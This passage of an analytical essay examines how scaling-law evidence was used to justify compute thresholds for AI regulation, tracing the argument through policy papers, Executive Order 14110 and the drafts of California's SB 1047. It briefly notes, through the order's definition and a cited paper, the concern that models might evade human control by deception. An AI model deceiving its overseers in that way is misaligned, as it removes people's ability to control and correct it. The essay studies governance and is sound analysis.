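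It is also about 100,000 times the compute of the largest standard run behind the 2020 curve. Kaplan and colleagues had expected their formulas to fail well before that point, but Appendix B doesn't mention this.

Appendix A also suggests using 10^26 FLOP as an exemption, so that academics and small firms could be sure the rules didn't apply to them. An exemption requires more than a correlation between compute and capability, because models below the line must have no reasonable chance of being dangerous. Scaling laws can't establish this, because they don't show how low the loss must be before a model becomes dangerous. The white paper supports the exemption by observing that no general model up to then appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and that probably none had used 10^26 FLOP. That observation becomes less reassuring as methods improve, and the authors acknowledge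 that the same number of operations will produce greater capabilities over time.

Heim and Koessler also describe the possible thresholds by comparing them with existing models. In 2024, they placed models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 operations below the frontier, those with 10^25 to 10^26 at the frontier, and those with 10^26 to 10^27 above it. They say the risk at each level is highly uncertain. In both papers, scaling laws help justify counting operations, but the candidate thresholds are based on the models developers had already trained.

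Scaling laws would fit a rule about multiples of compute more naturally than one that sets a fixed total. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that safety standards could prevent large jumps in capability by limiting a new model to some multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe. Under a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same proportion, and no particular total is special. The choice of multiple would still depend on how much a given fall in loss changes what the model can do.

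### Evidence that compute lowers loss

The papers have the most data for the first link in the chain, from compute to loss. Heim and Koessler cite Kaplan and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Hernandez and colleagues, Villalobos's review and Sutton's essay. Sutton's essay doesn't belong in this list because he didn't measure how loss depends on compute. He argued from the history of AI research that methods that use more computation work best in the long run.

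In a footnote, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites stronger evidence, OpenAI's report that a power law fitted to smaller models had predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately, including on data kept out of training. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 among the models that outside estimates place above 10^25 FLOP. If those estimates are right, OpenAI's result extends the evidence for a smooth loss curve well beyond GPT-3, to the European threshold.

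The white paper's appendix on scaling laws cites the same OpenAI report to show that GPT-4 had reversed some cases of inverse scaling, but it doesn't use the loss prediction. That prediction is also limited as evidence because OpenAI was reporting on its own model, and because a developer that can predict its own model's loss still doesn't know how the model will compare with a rival's.

### Evidence that a lower loss brings capability

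Heim and Koessler treat the link between loss and capability as a separate claim. To support it, they cite the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues, the Gopher paper, and a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues. The GPT-3 and Gopher papers each compared models of several sizes that one developer had trained on the same data. They are therefore good evidence that a developer's larger models do better, but weaker evidence that compute can be used to compare models from different developers.

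The wording of this claim changed slightly from one paper to the next. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* quotes Ganguli and colleagues, who wrote that as loss improves, performance tends to rise "on average" across "a number of downstream tasks". Heim and Koessler later wrote that improvements in loss "tend to correlate with improvements in capabilities on downstream tasks", leaving out "on average" and "a number of". The omission matters because Gadre and colleagues could forecast an average across tasks far more accurately than a single task. Heim and Koessler do qualify the claim a few pages later, noting that the relationship isn't always smooth and citing studies of inverse scaling.

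*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* provides more direct evidence by plotting MMLU scores against training compute and dataset size. The chart draws on Our World in Data and on Owen's study of public models, so it addresses the comparison a law requires. But it covers only one benchmark and, like Denain's comparison, can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of better data and methods. The article concludes only that training compute is a reasonable basis for estimating a model's capabilities before later enhancements such as fine-tuning.

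A footnote in the article cites the EU AI Act to support the statement that more training compute corresponds to greater capabilities. Recital 111 of the Act calls compute one of the relevant approximations for capability. The recital shows that legislators accepted this link, but citing it as evidence is circular because the Act itself relies on the link. The footnote also cites research and refers readers to the paper by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues on why benchmark scores are hard to predict.

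Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that recent advances in capability stem largely from the use of more training compute, and that people call this phenomenon "scaling laws". They cite Kaplan et al., Hoffmann et al., Hernandez et al. and Sutton's essay, but do not mention loss.

This misdescribes the scaling laws, which concern loss under fixed methods. They don't show how much of AI's past progress came from compute, because answering that question requires separating compute from improvements in data and methods. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a study by Thompson and colleagues that does address the question and credits computing power with at least half of the improvement. But that estimate implicitly includes the algorithmic changes developers needed to use the extra power.

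The lack of scaling laws in biology weakens the case for a compute threshold there. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such a threshold makes sense for specialised tools, such as programs that predict protein structure. Researchers have done little work on scaling laws for these tools, whose capabilities depend much more on data quality. The tools also need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would cover many developers. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds could work for language models focused on biology, but they note that evidence on scaling is scarce there too.

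### From capability to danger

The papers mostly argue for the last step, from capability to danger, and offer little measurement. Heim and Koessler argue that danger grows with capability, but they add in a footnote that a more capable model may also be more accurate and harder to trick, which would make some failures less likely. They say it is currently impossible to tell which trend is stronger because the data are lacking.

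Koessler and colleagues also treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. They say that a 2024 report on computing power and governance by Sastry and colleagues makes this claim explicitly, and that the 2023 white paper relies on it implicitly.

Several of the papers cite an experiment in which researchers had a drug-discovery program look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. According to Anderljung and colleagues, the program identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The experiment is good evidence that a useful ability can become a harmful one, but it does little to support a compute threshold because the program was a small, specialised model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites the experiment as an example of a risk that doesn't come from large models.

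### What happened to the caveats

All these papers qualify their use of compute, but in different ways. The white paper warns that loss doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. Koessler and colleagues, who include Anderljung, call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, and therefore recommend it only as an initial filter. They express less doubt about using compute to estimate capability. Their main reservation there is that people disagree about how long the scaling laws will last, which is a separate question from whether loss predicts ability today.

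Koessler and colleagues cite the white paper and the report by Sastry and colleagues for the claim that compute is a proxy for capability. The white paper citation leads to Appendix A, which refers to Appendix B, which contains the loss curve and the sentence citing Villalobos's review. Heim and Koessler also adapt several charts from Sastry and colleagues. These charts show the growth of training compute and its cost, so they help establish which developers a threshold would affect, but they contain no capability scores.

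*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* keeps the substance of the white paper's caveat. It explains the idea that more compute will keep producing more capable models by quoting Appendix B's sentence about reliable improvement, but leaves out the later concession about individual tasks. However, its own text says that capabilities don't follow compute in a smooth and predictable way, and a footnote quotes Owen's finding that individual tasks vary greatly. The abstract distinguishes less clearly between loss and capability. It says that a threshold can target a desired level of "performance" and the corresponding risk. The article uses "performance" to mean loss, but someone who reads only the abstract could easily take it to mean capability.

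The same article quotes *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci et al., 2023), which makes a version of the argument with no visible caveat. The paper describes large training compute and high parameter counts as "directly linked (via scaling laws) to higher capabilities", which it says make a system potentially more harmful. This extends a measured relation between compute and loss to capability and danger.

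Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, also compress the argument. They call scaling laws the bedrock of compute thresholds and describe them as a correlation between compute and a model's performance "and, hence, its base capabilities". With "hence", they present the link from performance to capabilities as a logical consequence, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Their footnote on scaling laws cites only Kaplan and colleagues, who measured loss.

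Pistillo and Villalobos's only caveat is that thresholds are imprecise, and a footnote cites other work for the reasons. They had less need to explain the limits, since their whole paper is about ways to raise a model's capabilities without a matching increase in training compute. But someone who read only their opening summary would learn that scaling laws connect compute to capability and miss the white paper's warning about individual tasks.

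The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it may look, because many of them share authors. Anderljung and Schuett contributed to both the white paper and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Koessler and Heim wrote one paper together and then each co-wrote another, Heim with Pistillo. Two of the papers cite a review by Villalobos for the link between compute and capability, and Villalobos co-wrote another of the papers. The white paper also states that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. One of its authors, Sara Hooker, later published a critique of compute as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler answer that the critique raises relevant problems but misdescribes how existing rules use the thresholds.

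## Why was unpredictability taken as a reason for a cautious threshold?

The papers that cite scaling laws as a reason to count operations also treat the laws' main limitation as a reason to act early. A scaling law can forecast a larger model's loss, but not its individual abilities. This makes compute a weaker proxy for danger, but it also means that a developer starting a record-sized training run doesn't know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The argument for caution runs as follows:

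1. Developers can predict the loss of a larger model.
2. They can't reliably predict which particular abilities it will have.
3. They therefore can't rule out a dangerous ability before training it.
4. So scrutiny should begin at a scale that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

The first two steps come from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They pointed out that any single task covers only a tiny part of what a language model can produce, so performance on that task can change quickly while the average changes smoothly, just as daily weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

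Ganguli and colleagues give the example of GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The step from 8% to 80% took about 13 times as much compute, only slightly more than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Ganguli and colleagues had not counted such jumps systematically, but in their experience jumps occurred on a minority of tasks and were "not especially rare".

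Ganguli and colleagues also described how an ability can be a surprise even when it improves smoothly, because people can give a language model any input and may not notice an ability until someone happens to try it. As an example, they asked language models to predict whether people arrested in a Florida county would reoffend, a use they thought nobody should adopt. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a program designed for the purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Accuracy had risen with model size, and above about 12 billion parameters the racial disparity had grown smoothly too, but the ability was unexpected because nobody had tested for it.

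Predictable loss makes this problem more pressing. Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws make large models a safer investment, because a company knows roughly how much general improvement its money will buy. Companies then have good reason to build larger models before anyone knows what those models can do. The paper's remedies include adversarial testing, better evaluation tools and research into sudden jumps in capability, but not a compute threshold.

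### From surprise to early scrutiny

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to dangerous abilities. They warned that developers could unintentionally train models with skills in hacking, deception or weapons design. They expected the risk to be concentrated at the frontier because more capable models give people more ways to do harm and researchers understand new kinds of model less well.

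Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test weaker models for early warning signs before a large run and try to forecast the new model's results. During the run, developers could repeat the tests at intervals and pause, or switch to a smaller model, if the results were worrying. But they acknowledged that some abilities appear only at greater scale, which makes forecasting from smaller models much harder. Reassuring results from a small model therefore can't fully establish that a larger one is safe.

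In their 2023 white paper on frontier AI, Anderljung and colleagues called this difficulty the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. They defined it as the possibility that dangerous capabilities arise "unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after release. They gave three reasons. First, some abilities improve suddenly, though they noted that researchers dispute this. Second, a general model can attempt more tasks than anyone can test. Third, users keep finding ways to improve a finished model's performance, for instance by asking it to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine.

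From this they concluded that, to be prudent, regulators should assume the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to need regulation. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* has 21 authors, seven of whom also contributed to the white paper, so the two papers aren't independent.

Anderljung and colleagues also explained why waiting for evidence of danger could be risky. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the parameters on public websites within a week. Thieves could also steal a model before its release. If a dangerous ability is discovered only after copies have spread, the developer can't withdraw them. This favours a trigger that developers can calculate before training, such as compute.

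*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI publication *Transformer*, proposed a procedure based on this argument. It addressed "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models don't yet have but may soon develop. It suggested setting a threshold above the compute of GPT-4 and below that expected for GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and regulators would restrict a model only if the test results justified it. If the tests found nothing dangerous at that scale, the threshold could rise.

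### When scrutiny is worth its cost

The fourth step follows from the third only with some estimate of how likely danger is and what is at stake. A developer can't completely rule out an unknown dangerous ability in a small model either, yet almost nobody wants to test every small model for bioweapons skills.

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, c the cost of scrutinising it, and H the harm that scrutiny would avoid if the model were dangerous. Scrutiny pays when the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost:

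p × H > c, or p > c / H

In an invented example, testing a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP costs $5 million, including the cost of delay, and a dangerous model would cause $100 billion of damage on average, just below the hundreds of billions that Shevlane and colleagues use to illustrate an extreme risk. Testing would prevent a tenth of that damage, because tests miss things and developers don't always act on the results. Then H is $10 billion, and testing is worth its cost if more than one model in 2,000 is dangerous. The table shows how this result changes with other invented assumptions.

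| Assumption | Cost per model | Harm avoided if the model is dangerous | Probability above which scrutiny pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $5 million | $10 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| Tests prevent only 1% of the damage | $5 million | $1 billion | 1 in 200 |
| Long delays make scrutiny ten times as costly | $50 million | $10 billion | 1 in 200 |
| The developer only notifies the regulator, which prevents 0.1% of the damage | $50,000 | $100 million | 1 in 2,000 |

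The last row shows that a cheap duty isn't necessarily good value. In this example, notification costs a hundredth as much as testing but also prevents a hundredth as much damage. In practice, its value depends mostly on what the regulator does after being notified.

Anderljung and colleagues list drawbacks of regulation that are hard to quantify, including slower innovation and the concentration of power in companies that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler recommend higher thresholds for stricter duties, which fits the formula if danger becomes more likely as compute grows. They would also let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, which would reduce the harm from a false alarm.

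Unpredictability leaves p, the chance that a model is dangerous, uncertain. If developers could forecast every ability, they could show that most planned models had almost no chance of being dangerous. Without such forecasts, a short record of harmless models does little to reduce the uncertainty. If 20 models in this range had all proved harmless, the share of dangerous ones could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the share was below 1 in 2,000 at the same confidence level would take about 6,000 harmless models, even if each one counted as an independent trial.

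But a record too short to show that p is low doesn't show that it is high. Without other evidence, the same statistics would support testing small models too. People dismiss small models mainly because these models do badly on related ordinary tasks and many users have tried them without serious harm. An estimate for larger models depends on similar judgements. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and think such estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. So two people can use the formula to find what they disagree about, but not to work out which value of p is right.

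### If abilities are unpredictable, why count compute?

The argument for caution seems to undermine the use of compute as a measure of capability. If nobody can predict which abilities a larger model will have, the amount of compute used to train it appears to be a poor guide to whether it will have a dangerous one.

The usual reply is that a filter only has to pick out the models more likely to be dangerous. A regulator who can't predict any particular ability can still expect models trained with more compute to have more abilities, though this is less reliable when comparing models from different developers.

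Transformer argued that the alternative, testing every new model directly, would mean running thousands of evaluations on models that can be expected to pose no danger, and that the expense would ruin many startups. At a hypothetical $5 million each, a thousand evaluations would cost $5 billion. Some other possible filters, such as the number of users, can only be measured after release.

The reply is weaker when new models differ in more than size. Shevlane and colleagues define frontier models partly by their novelty, which can come from a different design or training method as well as from scale. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a model trained with less compute than a known safe one could still be riskier if it had a better algorithm or dataset. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to scrutinise any substantially new model. Using it to justify a compute threshold also requires assuming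 that new dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the largest training runs.

Transformer gave two reasons to expect this: the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and the main companies were still scaling up. These reasons were sound in 2024, but they were based on how companies were building models at the time. Transformer acknowledged that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 might signal a change, and suggested that regulators could also count other kinds of compute.

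### Could forecasts replace caution?

Another objection is based on the finding that some apparent jumps in ability come from how tests are scored. If abilities actually improve smoothly, a regulator could ask developers for forecasts and require precautions only when a forecast looked worrying.

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues answered an early version of this objection much as Snell and colleagues did later. They argued that the all-or-nothing result is often what matters, and that a forecaster can't be sure which smoother measure to use. For example, a wrong answer to a maths problem could count as nearly right because the number is close or because the model made only one mistake in its working, and these two measures could lead to different forecasts.

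Later researchers forecast some jumps, so the second part of this answer is less convincing than it was in 2023. But none of those forecasts concerned a dangerous skill or an ability that nobody had thought to test. The reoffending experiment shows why smooth improvement isn't enough, since the models had been getting better at the task before anyone asked them to do it.

Forecasts and thresholds can also be used together. Both 2023 papers recommend that developers use smaller models to predict what a new model will be able to do. A law requiring such forecasts would still have to specify which developers must make them, and a compute threshold is one way to do that.

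With good forecasts, regulators could set a cautious threshold more precisely, using the predicted compute and the forecast's known error. One method for predicting jumps on ordinary benchmarks had errors equivalent to a nearly threefold difference in compute. If a method that accurate predicted that a dangerous skill would appear at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a regulator could reasonably start requiring tests at about 10^26 FLOP.

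### Why the science didn't set a number

When the thresholds were proposed, no one had a forecast of how much compute would produce dangerous abilities, and neither scaling laws nor research on emergent abilities provided a number to use instead. The loss curve has no bend where danger might begin. The best-known emergent abilities are harmless and appeared at widely different amounts of compute, all below both legal thresholds.

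If researchers knew how the probability of danger changes with compute, they could use the cost formula to set the threshold at the point where that probability first exceeds c / H. Some industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI regulator could choose a similar limit, but it would need reliable risk estimates to translate that limit into FLOP.

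Proposals instead based their thresholds on the size of the largest known models, as with the white paper's 10^26 FLOP and Transformer's line between GPT-4 and GPT-5. According to Heim and Koessler, a regulator in 2024 should have chosen 10^25 FLOP if it thought that models like GPT-4 already needed oversight, and 10^26 if it thought that no existing model had worrying abilities. In both cases, the regulator judges how dangerous existing models are and then looks up how much compute they used.

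Training cost was the other consideration. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at a low price for renting chips, the compute for a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and the compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. These costs show which developers could afford to comply with a rule, but not which models are dangerous.

Unpredictability suggested how large a safety margin might be. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can raise a model's capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and say that regulators could lower a threshold by about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements. To apply this margin, a regulator still needs an estimate of where danger begins. One who expected it to begin at 10^26 FLOP might choose a threshold of 10^25.

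A threshold based on one year's largest models soon stops marking the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. If developers had by then tested dozens of models above a threshold and found them safe, the original reason for setting it there would no longer apply.

Anderljung and colleagues considered a definition that would change with the evidence, covering only models expected to be more capable than the most capable ones already shown to lack dangerous abilities. They saw that regulators would struggle to tell in advance which new models it would cover. It is also difficult to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. If no severe risks had been found in a model but much uncertainty remained, they suggested monitoring it for perhaps 12 months before calling it safe. Even that might be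 too short, because GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much better it did when it reasoned step by step.

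## How much scaling-law reasoning is in Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047?

The figure of 10^26 operations entered American law on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and California's legislature used it again the next year in Senate Bill 1047. Earlier in 2023, the white paper on frontier AI had argued, with some gaps, that more compute lowers a model's loss, that lower loss makes it more capable, and that greater capability makes it more dangerous. The parts of the order and the bill that set the thresholds don't repeat that argument. Readers have to look for most of the reasoning behind the number in committee papers, successive drafts and the public debate over the bill.

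### The order's definition and its numbers

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the official text of the order, describes the models of concern in two ways. Section 3 defines a "dual-use foundation model" mostly by what it can do, in a definition that doesn't mention compute. The model must have broad training data, many possible uses and at least tens of billions of parameters. It must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

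Section 4.2 sets the reporting duties, and there the order relies on compute. It told the Secretary of Commerce to work out which models and data centres the duties should cover and to update those conditions regularly. Until the Secretary did so, these interim conditions applied:

| Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The developer reports its training plans, who holds the model's parameters, how it protects them, and the results of adversarial safety tests |
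| A model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations | The same |
| A data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second and a fast internal network | The owner reports its existence, location and computing power |
| A foreign customer training a model with more than 10^26 operations in such a data centre | The American cloud company reports the customer and the training run, under rules that Commerce was to propose |

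The data-centre threshold roughly captured owners who could train a reportable model in a little over a month. A peak speed of 10^20 operations per second is that of about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At 30% utilisation, those chips would take about 39 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) that an American developer crossing the compute threshold would spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies.

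### Reasons given and reasons missing

Neither section explains why the thresholds are 10^26 and 10^23. The stated purpose of the reporting duties is to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remains available, including for national defence. The order's opening mentions how fast AI capabilities are advancing but doesn't attribute this to compute. A passage on testing comes closer to the idea of a scaling trend. It told the Department of Energy to build tools to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities" but didn't specify a quantity to extrapolate from.

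The clause on foreign customers links compute to capability most directly. The Commerce Department was to decide which models had potential capabilities useful for malicious hacking. Until it did, a model "shall be considered to have" such capabilities if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster of the specified size. This legal presumption requires no evidence about any particular model. It is also practical, because a cloud company can count the chips a customer rents but usually can't test the customer's unfinished model.

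The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one and about a third of GPT-3's training compute. Little research has been done on scaling laws for biological models, so the lower threshold seems more likely to reflect a judgement that biology is especially dangerous than a prediction from scaling laws. Biological models also fit poorly with the order's own definition, which requires broad training data and a wide range of uses.

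Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposes most uses of compute thresholds, gave a simpler explanation of the order in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, soon after the veto of SB 1047. He thought the order was basically meant to ensure that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta told the government about their development and safety plans. A threshold for that purpose only has to pick out the companies with the largest training runs, which doesn't require a scaling law. However, the order's definition and its clause on hacking show that the drafters were also concerned with capability.

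President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In June 2026 he signed an order that instead calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to determine which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

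### SB 1047 started with a performance test

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists ten amended versions between that date and the final version in September, and the definition of a "covered model" changed considerably during that time.

The February version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform similarly on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models, and any model that fell short on a specific benchmark but had similar general capability.

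Under this definition, 10^26 operations mainly described a level of performance, and the words "in 2024" tied that level to the methods of that year. If a developer in 2027 matched it with a tenth of the compute, the new model would still be covered, even though it would fall below a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations.

The performance test's weakness was that its reference model probably didn't exist. The legislature's analysts wrote in June 2024 that the threshold was roughly ten times the compute of any existing model. A developer applying the test would have had to estimate how a model trained with 10^26 operations would score and compare its own planned model with that estimate. The evidence is weakest for forecasts like this, because they extrapolate benchmark scores to higher compute and compare models from different developers.

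The February bill also relied on forecasts for exemptions. Before training, a developer could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. One way to do this was to show that the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already considered safe. This assumes a model that does worse on ordinary tests won't do better at something dangerous. That is plausible for general models trained in similar ways, but much less so for a model trained specifically on biology or hacking.

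The California Chamber of Commerce objected to a later version of this exemption, arguing that developers would have to train and test a model before they could know whether it lacked hazardous capabilities. The Chamber was right that forecasting is difficult, but it overstated the obstacle. Under the February text, a developer that couldn't determine this in advance could still train the model if it took specified precautions and no unreasonable risk remained. It then had to test the finished model.

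### What replaced the performance test

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a spring version of the bill still described a performance test. By the 5 June version, the legislature had removed that test and added a cost test. The final bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), kept both changes.

| Version | New models covered |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | More than 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar expected benchmark performance, or similar general capability |
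| Spring 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected benchmark performance |
| 5 June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million |
| Final, until 2027 | The same |
| Final, from 2027 | More operations than a number set by a state agency, and a compute cost above $100 million |

The final bill also covered a model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, if that compute cost more than $10 million.

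The February version of SB 1047 could cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if it was capable enough. The final bill dropped this performance test, which was the definition's only direct link to capability, and covered a model only if its training was large and expensive enough, however capable the model was. This gave developers more certainty, because they could check both conditions before training without predicting test scores.

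The cost test also makes the threshold rise as computing gets cheaper. If p is the price of one operation, a new model is covered only when its training compute exceeds the larger of two amounts:

10^26 or $100 million / p

The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote in July that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, which would make SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds equivalent. At the lower price that Heim and Koessler used, about $70 million, a model would already have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet both thresholds. If the price fell to $25 million, it would need 4 × 10^26.

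The performance test and the cost test would therefore have moved the compute threshold in opposite directions. Suppose, using invented rates, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance each year, and that the price of an operation falls by 30% a year. After three years, a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations by using 1.25 × 10^25, and the February bill would have covered the new model. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million at the start, the final bill's threshold would have risen to 2.9 × 10^26 operations, about 23 times the compute used to train that new model.

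The state agency could have done little to correct this. From 2027 it was to update the number of operations every year so that the definition reflected the scientific literature and covered models posing a significant risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. The agency could raise the effective threshold as much as the evidence justified, but it could not change the $100 million test, which would also rise with inflation, so it could not cover a dangerous model that cost less than that to train.

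The list of evidence for the agency to consider had a similar gap. It included the compute used for covered models that had been identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, but a dangerous model below the threshold was not a covered model, so it would have been left out. The agency could still have learned of such a model from the scientific literature or from the academics and companies it had to consult.

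### The legislature's reasoning

SB 1047 opens with four findings, which cover California's lead in AI, the technology's benefits, the possibility that future AI could help create weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, and the state's role in managing those risks. None connects compute with capability. Compute is mentioned only in a statement that academic researchers and startups should have access to it.

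*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis for a hearing on 18 June 2024, contains more reasoning (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). It describes the bill as resting on the idea that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold". For that reason, the committee removed the exemption for models that developers expected to be safe. Removing the exemption treats the threshold as more than an initial filter, although developers of models above it would still have tested their own models and could have released those that passed.

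The committee acknowledged how little anyone knew. It thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to cause a critical harm, but that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day do so as data and designs improved. It also thought models trained with 10^26 operations might prove completely harmless. It wanted an agency to revise the number as new evidence emerged, so it evidently regarded 10^26 as provisional.

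However, the committee's first example fails because of the cost test. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, far below the $100 million minimum, which the agency couldn't change. The committee noticed a milder version of this problem and wrote that the legislature might have to amend the cost test if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

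The committee also doubted that compute was a good measure for fine-tuning. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which it took to be roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's original training used 65 million times as many, or 13 trillion, according to a leak that the committee considered only roughly reliable. The bill would have treated a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning used nearly a third of the original compute threshold. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily a new dangerous skill, but the comparison shows that a small amount of compute can matter a great deal if it is used on the right data.

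When the committee discusses the thresholds, it cites an investment firm's article on Llama 3 for the compute of current models and the EU AI Act for a comparable number, but it doesn't cite the loss curves. Its analysis does include the argument from unpredictability, in a quotation from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. One reason the center gives for regulating before harm occurs is that it's difficult to predict what new systems can do at specific tasks.

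### Where the 10^26 came from

SB 1047's drafters almost certainly worked from the text of the executive order. Foley & Lardner wrote that the bill's threshold mirrored the order's, and Ball also traced the number to the order. The wording supports them. Both texts count "integer or floating-point operations", and both describe a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking" with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. The February bill gives the network speed as "over 100 gigabits", without the order's "per second", which a later version of the bill restored.

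The threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 may have come from the white paper on frontier AI, which had suggested that number a few months earlier. But 10^26 was also the first power of ten above the largest training runs that outsiders knew of, so the drafters could have chosen it independently as a round number just beyond existing models. The order's sections on thresholds cite no research that would show where the number came from.

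Even if the drafters followed the white paper, the most they took from the scaling laws was the choice to measure training compute, because the white paper's number came from the size of existing training runs.

### The argument over the proxy

On a campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's supporters described models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and others with similar capabilities, as "substantially more powerful than any model that exists today". The bill's final text didn't contain this claim. It was a reasonable expectation in early 2024, because developers with ten times the compute had usually built better models, but it didn't show that the new models would be dangerous.

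West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Wiener defended the bill by stressing that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which would exempt most smaller startups. The cost test works well for sparing small companies, but it is a weaker measure of danger than a count of operations because it also depends on the market price of renting chips.

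Ball thought any compute threshold would eventually fail. If it stayed fixed, falling prices would make more and more small companies subject to it. If lawmakers raised it, better methods would give models below it the same capabilities. He pointed out that within 18 months of GPT-4's launch, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks. Matching scores on some benchmarks don't prove equal ability at dangerous tasks. Still, the February bill would probably have covered such models once they reached its reference level, and the final bill would not.

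Ball also argued that developers could hide a large run by dividing it among several data centres. This objection applies mainly to the duties of cloud companies. The order's clause on foreign customers applied only to models trained in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, so a run spread over smaller sites would have escaped it. SB 1047 required cluster operators to check customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, but an operator that hosted only part of a run might not have noticed that the customer was using that much. The developer's duties depended on the total compute used for the model, wherever the chips were.

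Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his letter to the state senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and the number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. He also warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

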